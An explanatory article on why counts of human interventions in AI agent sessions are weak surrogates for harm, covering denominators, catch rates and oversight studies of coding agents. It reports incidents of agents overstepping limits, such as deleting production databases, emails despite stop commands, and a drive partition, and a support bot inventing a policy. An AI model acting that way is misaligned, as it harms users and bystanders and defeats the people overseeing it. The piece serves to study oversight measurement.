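# Human interventions and overrides as surrogate measures of harm from AI agents

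## What intervention counts are and why people use them in place of harm rates

An intervention count records how often people stop, correct, refuse or take over what an AI system is doing. Companies that build or run AI agents keep such counts, developers of self-driving cars keep similar ones, and both often read a falling count as a sign of greater safety. They use these counts because harm is slow and expensive to measure, while interventions are already logged. Similarly, doctors who test blood-pressure drugs often measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Medical statisticians call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint, and they have worked out in some detail when to trust one.

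Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a job, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, with Claude itself judging which sessions had succeeded. These figures don't show whether Claude Code became safer.

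The agent had apparently become more useful, which is roughly what Anthropic concluded. Safety is harder to infer from these numbers. The drop could have occurred because the agent made fewer dangerous mistakes, because staff had got used to the tool and watched it less closely, or because a new version of the software asked for permission less often.

Claude Code used to ask the user before each action by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it rates as risky, so most requests never reach a human. Human refusals therefore fall as soon as auto mode is switched on, even if the agent behaves the same way.

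In this case Anthropic also measured harm, by having a model grade the severity of actions in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a production database graded 7. A harmful action of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough, since flagged sessions are not a random sample and auto mode was still optional at the time. But the refusal count would have fallen just as far if the two percentages had been reversed.

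### What people count

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that even the leading companies stress different properties. Anthropic's working definition is enough here. It describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The tools matter because they let the agent take actions that a human can stop.

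An intervention is any act by which a human stops, corrects, refuses or takes over what the agent is doing. An override is an intervention in which the human replaces a system's decision or warning with their own, as when a doctor prescribes a drug despite a warning on the screen. In an escalation, the agent or the software around it hands the case to a human. Escalations are common. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and Anthropic found that on such tasks it stops itself more often than users interrupt it. If a team includes escalations in its intervention count, training the agent to ask when unsure will raise the count, even though most people would call that change an improvement.

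The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by some stated amount of use. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, gives two versions:

$$\text{InterventionRate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i \qquad\qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $h_i$ is 1 if a human stepped in during task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $H_i$ is the number of interventions in that task, and $T_i$ is the number of steps the agent took. The left formula gives the share of tasks with any intervention, and the right one gives interventions per step.

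The share of tasks with an intervention and the number of interventions per step can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and users intervene once on each of 20 tasks. That is 20% of tasks and one intervention per 100 steps. If users intervene on only 10 tasks after an update, but three times on each, the share of tasks falls to 10% while the rate rises to 1.5 interventions per 100 steps.

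Robotics researchers sometimes measure interventions by how long they last. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps during which an intervention is active, and counts the robot's own requests for help as interventions. One long takeover can therefore raise the rate more than several brief ones. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold at which the robot asks for help, according to the survey.

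The definition of an intervention can matter even more than the formula. Xu includes manual approval, so every permission request under Claude Code's old default counts as an intervention, including the 97% that users approved. If only refusals count, the figure is about one-thirtieth as large.

A harm rate is the same kind of fraction, with harmful events in the numerator. Xu's nearest equivalent is the policy violation rate, the share of tasks in which the agent takes an unsafe action, leaks private data or produces forbidden content. Lassiter and Bent add a measure from Rabanser and colleagues that accounts for severity. A model classifies each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity among those tasks. If 2% of tasks contain a violation and the average severity is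 0.5, the risk is 0.01. Both surveys list the intervention rate under safety alongside these measures, but neither gives an equation for deriving one from the other.

### Why harm is hard to measure directly

Interventions are appealing as a measure partly because people already oversee the agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. These people generate data without any extra work. At Anthropic's December average, a thousand sessions would include about 3,300 interventions, enough to notice a change within days.

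Serious harm is (one hopes) much rarer, and rare events need enormous samples. Suppose a team watches $n$ sessions and sees no harm at all. If the true rate is $p$ per session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

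The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that did not appear in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

The rule requires relatively few runs when harms are common. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark for agents that act on networks, uses it to plan experiments, and a few hundred damage-free runs are enough to support a damage rate below 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 harm-free sessions, or about 474,000 sessions if a single harm occurs.

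These numbers also hold only if somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "no serious adverse effects" claim how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Harm from agents can be hard to detect, since a leaked password may come to light months later or never. If monitoring finds only half of all harms, the bound doubles to $6/n$, and the 300,000 sessions become 600,000.

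Showing that a new version causes less harm than the old one is harder still. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean test result should shift belief between a harm rate $p$ and a lower rate $rp$. To shift the odds by a factor $\tau$ (0.05 means twenty to one in favour of the lower rate), the number of harm-free trials must be about

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

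AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an agent causes no harm on any of them, the odds of a 0.1% harm rate against a 0.05% one are multiplied by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. If the harm rate is 1 in 100,000, the formula requires about 600,000 sessions without harm for twenty-to-one evidence that an update has halved it. Even an agent with the lower rate would cause three harms on average in that many sessions, so it would cause none only about one time in twenty. In practice the team would have to wait for harms to occur under both versions and count them.

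A bound on how often harm happens also doesn't tell us how severe it will be. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that if an event too unlikely to detect can do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures. Counting interventions doesn't solve this problem, and it makes it easier to forget how little harm data there is.

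### Correlates and surrogates

A surrogate endpoint is an outcome that researchers measure in place of the one that matters, the true endpoint, because the surrogate comes sooner, happens more often or costs less to measure. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a trial that measured blood pressure two months after patients entered it. The true endpoints were stroke, heart disease, heart failure and death, which take years and many more patients to show up. Between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

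Manyara and colleagues also list the drawbacks of using a surrogate. The effect on the true endpoint becomes less certain, and a shorter, smaller trial gives less information about side effects. The same is true for agents, because a team that settles a question by counting interventions in a few hundred sessions doesn't run the 300,000 sessions in which a rare harm might have appeared.

For AI agents, the counterpart of the drug is a release, meaning any change to the agent or its supervision whose effect someone wants to judge. The intervention rate is the proposed surrogate, and harm caused by the agent is the true endpoint.

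An intervention count is a surrogate for harm only if the change a release makes to the count predicts the change it makes to harm. A correlation across sessions isn't enough to show this. Sessions with many interventions may well have more harm, if only because difficult tasks produce more of both. Switching to auto mode, for example, removes most of the occasions for refusing but leaves the tasks as difficult as before, so the earlier correlation between refusals and harm doesn't predict how the switch affects harm.

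People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections surely prevented damage, but a release that only made the agent faster would lower this count and could leave harm unchanged.

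Statisticians distinguish two kinds of association between a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for. An individual-level association holds across single cases, such as when patients with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, or sessions with fewer interventions contain less harm. A trial-level association is between effects, such as when the drugs that lower blood pressure more across many trials also prevent more strokes. For agents, it would mean that across many releases, those that cut interventions more also cut harm more. A company can look for the individual-level association in one month's logs. The trial-level association bears more directly on whether the next release is safer, but finding it takes a history of releases with harm measured for each. Formal tests exist for both, and medicine has several surrogates that seemed sound on individual-level evidence and then misled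 regulators.

Taking a patient's blood pressure does not by itself prevent a stroke, but an intervention may prevent the harm it is used to measure. A count of interventions can therefore fall because agents are doing less that needs stopping, or because people are failing to stop it, in which case more harm may occur.

How people supervise also changes with experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, while the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is far more plausible than the agent being nearly twice as dangerous when experienced users run it. Experienced users may also give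 it harder work. If so, an influx of beginners would lower the average interrupt rate even if the agent stayed the same, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

Intervention counts also depend on what the user is shown. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. It recommends measuring whether supervisors detect problems, how good their interventions are and how well the system recovers, instead of just noting that an approval step exists, as many evaluations do.

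### Alarm or replacement

Intervention counts are still useful as an alarm. If interruptions double the day after a release, an engineer can read thirty of the sessions to find out why. The agent may have started deleting files, or a server may have been slow, in which case the engineer has spent an afternoon on a false alarm. An alarm only has to go off more often when something is wrong than when nothing is, so a count that correlates fairly loosely with harm can be good enough, provided nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof of safety.

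The count replaces harm data when a company ships a new version, or a regulator permits wider use, because the intervention rate has fallen below a set threshold, without anyone measuring harm first. If the count was wrong, no later step corrects it, and the harm falls on the agent's users and anyone else its actions affect. This use needs trial-level evidence from releases similar to the one under review. Kaur likewise requires any proxy in AI safety testing to predict the real outcome in the population where people will use the system.

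Removing the human is the decision that a low intervention rate supports least, though it is an obvious one to want to make. The rate is measured only in sessions where somebody could step in. Once nobody can, the count will be zero however much harm the agent does.

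## Choosing the harm, the events to count and the denominator

Which harm to measure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to remove human supervisors needs to know the unsupervised harm, which is the harm the same agent would cause on the same tasks if nobody could intervene. A company deciding whether to ship an update while keeping its supervisors mainly needs to know the realised harm, which is the harm that occurs despite supervision. The difference between the two is the harm that interventions prevent.

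An intervention count can increase as one of these harms increases and the other decreases. Suppose a coding agent attempts something harmful 20 times in 1,000 sessions and users stop 15 of the attempts. For simplicity, assume users never intervene needlessly.

| | Harmful attempts (unsupervised harm) | Attempts that users stop (the count) | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 15 | 5 |
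| The agent improves | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Users pay less attention | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The agent gets worse and users are on guard | 40 | 37 | 3 |

When users pay less attention, the count falls almost as much as when the agent improves, but realised harm more than doubles. When the agent gets worse and users are alert, the count rises and unsupervised harm doubles, but realised harm falls. Someone who sees only the middle column can't tell which of these has happened.

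The harm an agent would cause without supervision is harder to measure than the harm it causes under supervision, because nobody can observe it while supervision is in place. If a user stops an agent at step 12 of 50, nobody sees the remaining steps, which might have been harmless or worse. A team can let the agent continue in an isolated copy of the system to see what it does, but the result may not reflect unsupervised use, because people may give an agent different tasks when they don't plan to watch it.

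Some of what people call harm is neither realised nor unsupervised in this sense. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 public records of agent failures, separates harm that happened from harm that researchers only demonstrated. Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, which the registry counts as harm that happened. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a harmed customer, so the registry lists that event as demonstrated.

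The most common harm can look different when only incidents from real use are counted. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, and the largest root cause, at 41%, is an agent following instructions from an untrusted source. But 62 of the 72 incidents that occurred in real use had no attacker. A team that used the whole catalogue to choose which harm to measure would probably choose attacks, even though its users would mostly be dealing with accidents.

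### Harms that a supervisor cannot see or stop

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what people could do when an agent failed. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 in which a deployed system failed people who were using or encountering it. The systems include chatbots and voice assistants as well as agents that run code. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can belong to several. They also coded autonomy as low if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) and high if the agent took the lead (242).

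In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or was about to do. One user asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone, so an intervention log for that session could well be empty.

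In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those were at high autonomy. A coding agent running in Cursor, a code editor, deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, people tried to regain control and failed. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone. The agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. A log of that session would contain several interventions, which would look like good supervision unless somebody had also recorded whether they worked.

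The person watching may also have no reason to object, because the harm falls on somebody else. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that explored a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list, and could not restore the member's place when its user asked. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The affected customers had never interacted with the agent, so they couldn't have interrupted it.

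Other harms occur long after the session. Lovable, a tool that builds web applications, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of delayed harm across almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. They scanned the code before and after each commit (a saved change to a project) with Semgrep, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw. Commits introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines when an agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.15 when a human and an agent had shared the writing.

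Users corrected or rejected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, however much of the code it had written, and the share of turns they interrupted varied only between 3.5% and 5.2%. The rate of flaws therefore tripled while the rate of intervention hardly changed. A flaw that a scanner finds may never hurt anyone, and the developers and projects differed between the groups, so the comparison doesn't show what a release would do. It does show that delayed harm can differ greatly with almost no difference in what users do during the session.

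The severity of a harm depends partly on what the agent leaves intact. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. With a recent backup, restoring the files would have taken an hour or two. A team should therefore grade severity after people have tried to recover, and record separately whether they succeeded. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, which is few enough for a team to examine them much more closely than the rest.

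Public incident records don't show how often humans could have helped. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the damage, or who suffered it.

Incident databases also capture some kinds of harm more often than others. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt AI systems, notes that a harm somebody averts quietly is less likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that sudden, newsworthy events are more likely to be reported than slow or private harm. These databases can help identify kinds of harm to look for, but they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs.

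### What produces each kind of event

Users can refuse an action only when the software prompts them for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Refusals would have fallen over those months even if the agent, the tasks and how careful users were had stayed the same.

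Users have to be watching an agent to interrupt it, but they can correct it after it has finished. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so including corrections makes the count about ten times larger. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, defines pushback as correcting, rejecting, interrupting or redirecting the agent. This excludes answering the agent's question or adding information the agent could not have had.

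Anyone counting interventions also has to decide where one event ends and the next begins. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts all the comments that people address to the agent before its next session as one intervention. Twelve mistakes therefore count as one intervention if a reviewer lists them all at once, but as twelve if the reviewer raises one per session.

A take-over, in which the human does some of the agent's work, can be a rescue or ordinary teamwork. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes people sharing a workspace with an agent and completing one of its pending subtasks while it handled another. The same people disengaged completely from the agent's work at some point in 69% of turns, and during those periods they could not have intervened.

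A rollback occurs when a person deletes or reverses work the agent has already done. Rollbacks are a useful addition to interruptions because they can pick up harm that nobody noticed during the session, but they also pick up abandoned experiments and changes of mind. Users in the *SWE-chat* data kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything and 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

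An agent's questions depend on how its developer trained it and on the product it runs in. Anthropic found that Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to request approval. Findings also differ on how common the questions are. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas in Anthropic's data questions outnumbered interruptions.

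Software can also hand a case to a person under a fixed rule. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, so changing either threshold changes the number of escalations. Another agent may deal with a case before it reaches a person. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs and raised 125 escalations. An agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them and passed 29 to the human. Of those 29, 6 were corrections of an agent that had gone off track and 10 clarified the task. The project therefore had 125, 29 or 6 events, depending on whether one counts all escalations, those that reached the human, or only the corrections.

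Customer-service bots hand a conversation over to a person when the customer asks for one, when the bot has no answer, or when a company rule requires it, such as for large refunds. A company can reduce the number of hand-overs by making the "speak to a person" button harder to find. A bot that shows no doubt when it is wrong may not hand over at all. Cursor's support bot told customers that a login fault was normal under a policy that did not exist, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

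The number of times an agent needs help can also differ from the number of times it gets help. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of coding agents, proposes an intervention-demand rate, which is the share of work cycles in which the agent asks for help or gets stuck in a way that a human needs to fix. Eighteen of the study's sessions ended with the agent asking for permission to extend a protected test, and the records don't show that anyone replied. A count of human interventions would miss all eighteen. The proposed rate excludes planned approvals and safety stops, which makes sense for measuring how much help an agent needs. A team measuring harm should include safety stops, since they are the interventions most likely to have prevented harm.

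### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest published account of how people intervene in an agent's work. It uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions and from 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the underlying conversations instead of reading them themselves.

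In this study, a turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The study measured experience by the number of sessions since a user signed up. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and by about the 750th session, users fully auto-approved actions in more than 40% of sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and improvements to the product all contributed.

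Anthropic reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but it does not define an intervention. Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, counted an average of 4.1 human turns per staff transcript in August 2025, the month when interventions averaged 5.4 per session. A user can interrupt a turn only once, so if a transcript is roughly a session, the 5.4 must include acts other than interruptions, perhaps approvals.

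The reasons Claude inferred for users' interruptions do not include danger. They include missing context, corrections and slowness, as well as users wanting to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code (7% of interruptions), and users changing their requirements (5%). Some of the interruptions classed as corrections, or as cases where Claude was "excessive", may have involved dangerous actions, and the list covers only about two thirds of interruptions.

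The study did not measure harm. Claude scored the risk of each action from 1 to 10 based on how bad things could be if something went wrong, not on whether anything did. The other safety figures concern supervision. Agents with at least one apparent safeguard took 80% of the actions, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic treats these figures as upper estimates because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement when there was none.

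Anthropic lists further limits. The data come from one company's models over a few months, and the Claude Code results are overwhelmingly about software, where people can test the output before using it. Claude Code's defaults at the time also pushed beginners towards approving each action. In the data from other companies' agents, the researchers could not link actions into sessions, and some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably security tests.

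A randomised test avoids the problem of changing users and tasks. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that notices when a coding agent is going wrong and automatically corrects it. In a live comparison, engineers whose agents used the system intervened 4.2% less often per session, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. The intervention figure is more exactly a measure of how much oversight engineers supplied, although *Wink* treats it as a direct measure of how much the agent required. Part of the drop may be software intervening where a human used to.

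### Choosing the denominator

Let $I$ be the number of interventions, $S$ the number of sessions, $T$ the number of turns and $A$ the number of actions the agent takes. The three usual rates are linked:

$$\frac{I}{S}=\frac{I}{T}\times\frac{T}{S}\qquad\qquad \frac{I}{T}=\frac{I}{A}\times\frac{A}{T}$$

Interventions per session can fall just because sessions have fewer human turns. Among Anthropic's staff, human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, while the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. If staff had interrupted the same share of turns throughout, interruptions per session would have dropped by a third. Human turns fell even though tasks became more complex over the same period.

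An invented release with changes of about that size shows how far the rates can diverge:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Turns | 6,000 | 4,000 | −33% |
| Agent actions | 60,000 | 80,000 | +33% |
| Interventions | 300 | 240 | −20% |
| Interventions per session | 0.30 | 0.24 | −20% |
| Interventions per 100 turns | 5.0 | 6.0 | +20% |
| Interventions per 100 actions | 0.50 | 0.30 | −40% |

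Suppose that one action in 10,000 causes realised harm under both versions. Harm then rises from 6 cases to 8 in the same number of sessions, while interventions per session fall by a fifth. A team that divides harm by actions and interventions by sessions would report steady harm and fewer interventions, even though its users would be worse off.

Published figures give a similar reversal, with experts interrupting nearly twice as often as novices per turn but a quarter less often per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt sets off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. Novices interrupt 5% of turns and experts 9%, which works out to 1 interruption per 100 actions for novices and 0.75 for experts. The calculation is only illustrative, because one study ranked people by sessions completed and the other by the expertise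 they showed on the task.

Actions are the closest of the three to opportunities for harm, but one action may read a file while another runs a script that changes a thousand files. The rate also depends on whose actions are counted. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention and divides the number of interventions by all actions, including the human's. With 100 agent actions and four take-overs of 5 human actions each, the rate is 4 in 120, or 3.3%. If each take-over lasts 25 actions, the rate falls to 2%, although the human is doing far more of the work. *Everything but the Software* avoids this problem by recording human minutes separately from the number of events.

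Actions that nobody could have watched cause a larger distortion, because they increase the denominator but can't lead to an intervention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. As unattended work grows, the intervention rate falls even if the agent hasn't changed. A team should therefore calculate the rate only over periods when somebody was present and able to intervene, and report separately how much of the agent's work those periods cover. The rate will still miss some failures, because people don't always notice the ones that happen in front of them.

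### A specification to fill in before counting

A team should write down its definitions before it sees any results, and start a new data series whenever a definition changes. Regulators face the same problem when they change reporting rules, as California did for self-driving cars. The example entries below are for a company that wants to ship a new version of a coding agent under its current supervision.

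| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Ship the new version to existing users |
| Harm | Realised harm that the user did not ask for: lost data, leaked secrets, outages, security flaws |
| Severity | Grade 7 or above out of 10, plus anything nobody can restore within a day |
| People affected | The user, the user's employer and outsiders |
| Waiting time | Harm that comes to light within 90 days of the session |
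| Events in the count | Refusals, interruptions, rescue take-overs and rollbacks within a week, with a separate total for each |
| Events logged separately | The agent's questions, hand-overs by software, routine approvals |
| Grouping | Several acts of one kind in the same turn make one event; note whether it worked and how many minutes it took |
| Denominator | Agent actions while a person was present; give turns and sessions too |
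| Missing logs | Report the rate as unknown, with the share of sessions that have complete logs |
| Settings to hold fixed | Approval mode, permission rules, thresholds for handing over |
| Mix of use | Separate rates for new and experienced users, and for easy and hard tasks |

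## Measuring how many failures humans catch

An intervention count says little about harm unless we know the catch rate, which is the share of an agent's harmful attempts that humans stop in time. Let $F$ be the number of harmful attempts in some period, $c$ the catch rate, and $P$ the number of precautionary interventions, meaning interventions in cases that would have caused no harm. The intervention count $I$ and the realised harm $H$ are then

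$$I = cF + P \qquad\qquad H = (1-c)F$$

If nobody could intervene, every attempt would succeed, so $F$ is also the unsupervised harm. Here are three invented releases, with figures per 1,000 sessions:

| Release | Harmful attempts $F$ | Catch rate $c$ | Precautionary interventions $P$ | Count $I$ | Realised harm $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 | 40 | 48 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | 20 | 24 | 6 |
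| C | 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 24 | 1 |

Suppose a company running release A of an agent is considering replacing it with B or C, either of which would halve the number of interventions. B is as dangerous as A, but its users are half as likely to step in, whether or not anything is wrong. C gives users half as many reasons to step in, and they stay as alert as before. B causes six times as much harm as C, even though the number of interventions is the same.

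Solving the two equations for harm gives

$$H = \frac{1-c}{c}\,(I-P)$$

If $c$ and $P$ both stay constant, harm rises and falls with the count. With a catch rate of 0.8, four fewer interventions mean one fewer harm. If $c$ is constant and $P$ changes in proportion to $F$, as it does between A and C, harm is proportional to the count, so halving the count means halving the harm.

Even when the count falls along with harm, the drop can be too small to notice. If C had kept all 40 of A's precautionary interventions, its count would have been 44, compared with 48 for A. Harm would have halved, but the count would have fallen by only 8%, which a team could easily dismiss as noise.

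$c$ and $P$ probably change together, because a nervous user stops the agent more often whether or not it is failing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulation they hadn't noticed. Those stops count as catches because they prevented the harm, but on a website without manipulative design the same habit would produce precautionary interventions. Users who relax will make fewer of both kinds of stop, as in release B.

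### How much people catch

To measure the catch rate $c$, researchers need cases in which they already know what is wrong, and they usually have to build them. They can't calculate $c$ from an approval rate, such as Anthropic's 97% figure, without knowing how many of the approved requests a careful person would have refused.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed the decisions of 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required. The other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

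Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In one group, people approved or denied every action. In another, a language model allowed 8 harmless actions by itself and passed the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the person. People in the third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant was always allowed, had to ask, or was never allowed to spend money, send or publish information, delete things, or read private information.

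| Group | People | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model reviewed first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

People who approved each action therefore had a catch rate of about 60%. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the day's goals required, which gives some idea of $P$. The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw.

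A count of refusals would have ranked these two groups the wrong way round. People who approved each action refused 4.2 overreaching actions each, compared with 1.9 for people who wrote rules. But only 2.8 overreaching actions per person went ahead in the group that approved each action, compared with 4.2 in the group that wrote rules. (The rules blocked another 0.9 per person automatically.)

An assistant can overreach without causing harm, so some of the approvals were probably reasonable. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to call, but many travellers would welcome it. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises this group's catch rate from 60% to 68%.

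The study has other limits. Participants had no money or private data at stake, and they finished in about 11 minutes on average. More than a third of the actions were overreaching, which is probably far more than most users encounter, and people may look harder when problems are common. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group that wrote rules, to even out the group sizes. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the group that wrote rules did even worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The three arrangements differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more. The difference between the group that wrote rules and the group with model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

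Anthropic found a much lower catch rate when it tested people on dangerous commands. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier behind auto mode caught 89%. Yan's participants may have caught a higher share than Anthropic's testers partly because they read plain-language descriptions of what the assistant wanted to do.

The same number of catches implies very different amounts of harm at these catch rates. At 80%, people miss one failure for every four they catch. At 60%, they miss two for every three, and at 13.6%, more than six for every one. A team that took its catch rate from the wrong study could misestimate harm by a factor of ten or more.

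Catch rates also differ widely between failures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed 75% on a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 8% on another task.

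A new release can therefore change the catch rate even if its users don't change. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, 50 that people catch 75% of the time and 50 that they catch 8% of the time. On average, people catch 41.5 and miss 58.5. If an update removes 40 of the easy mistakes, people catch 11.5 and miss 48.5. Catches fall by 72%, but harm, counted as missed mistakes, falls by only 17%. This could happen quite often, because developers presumably start by fixing the mistakes that users complain about.

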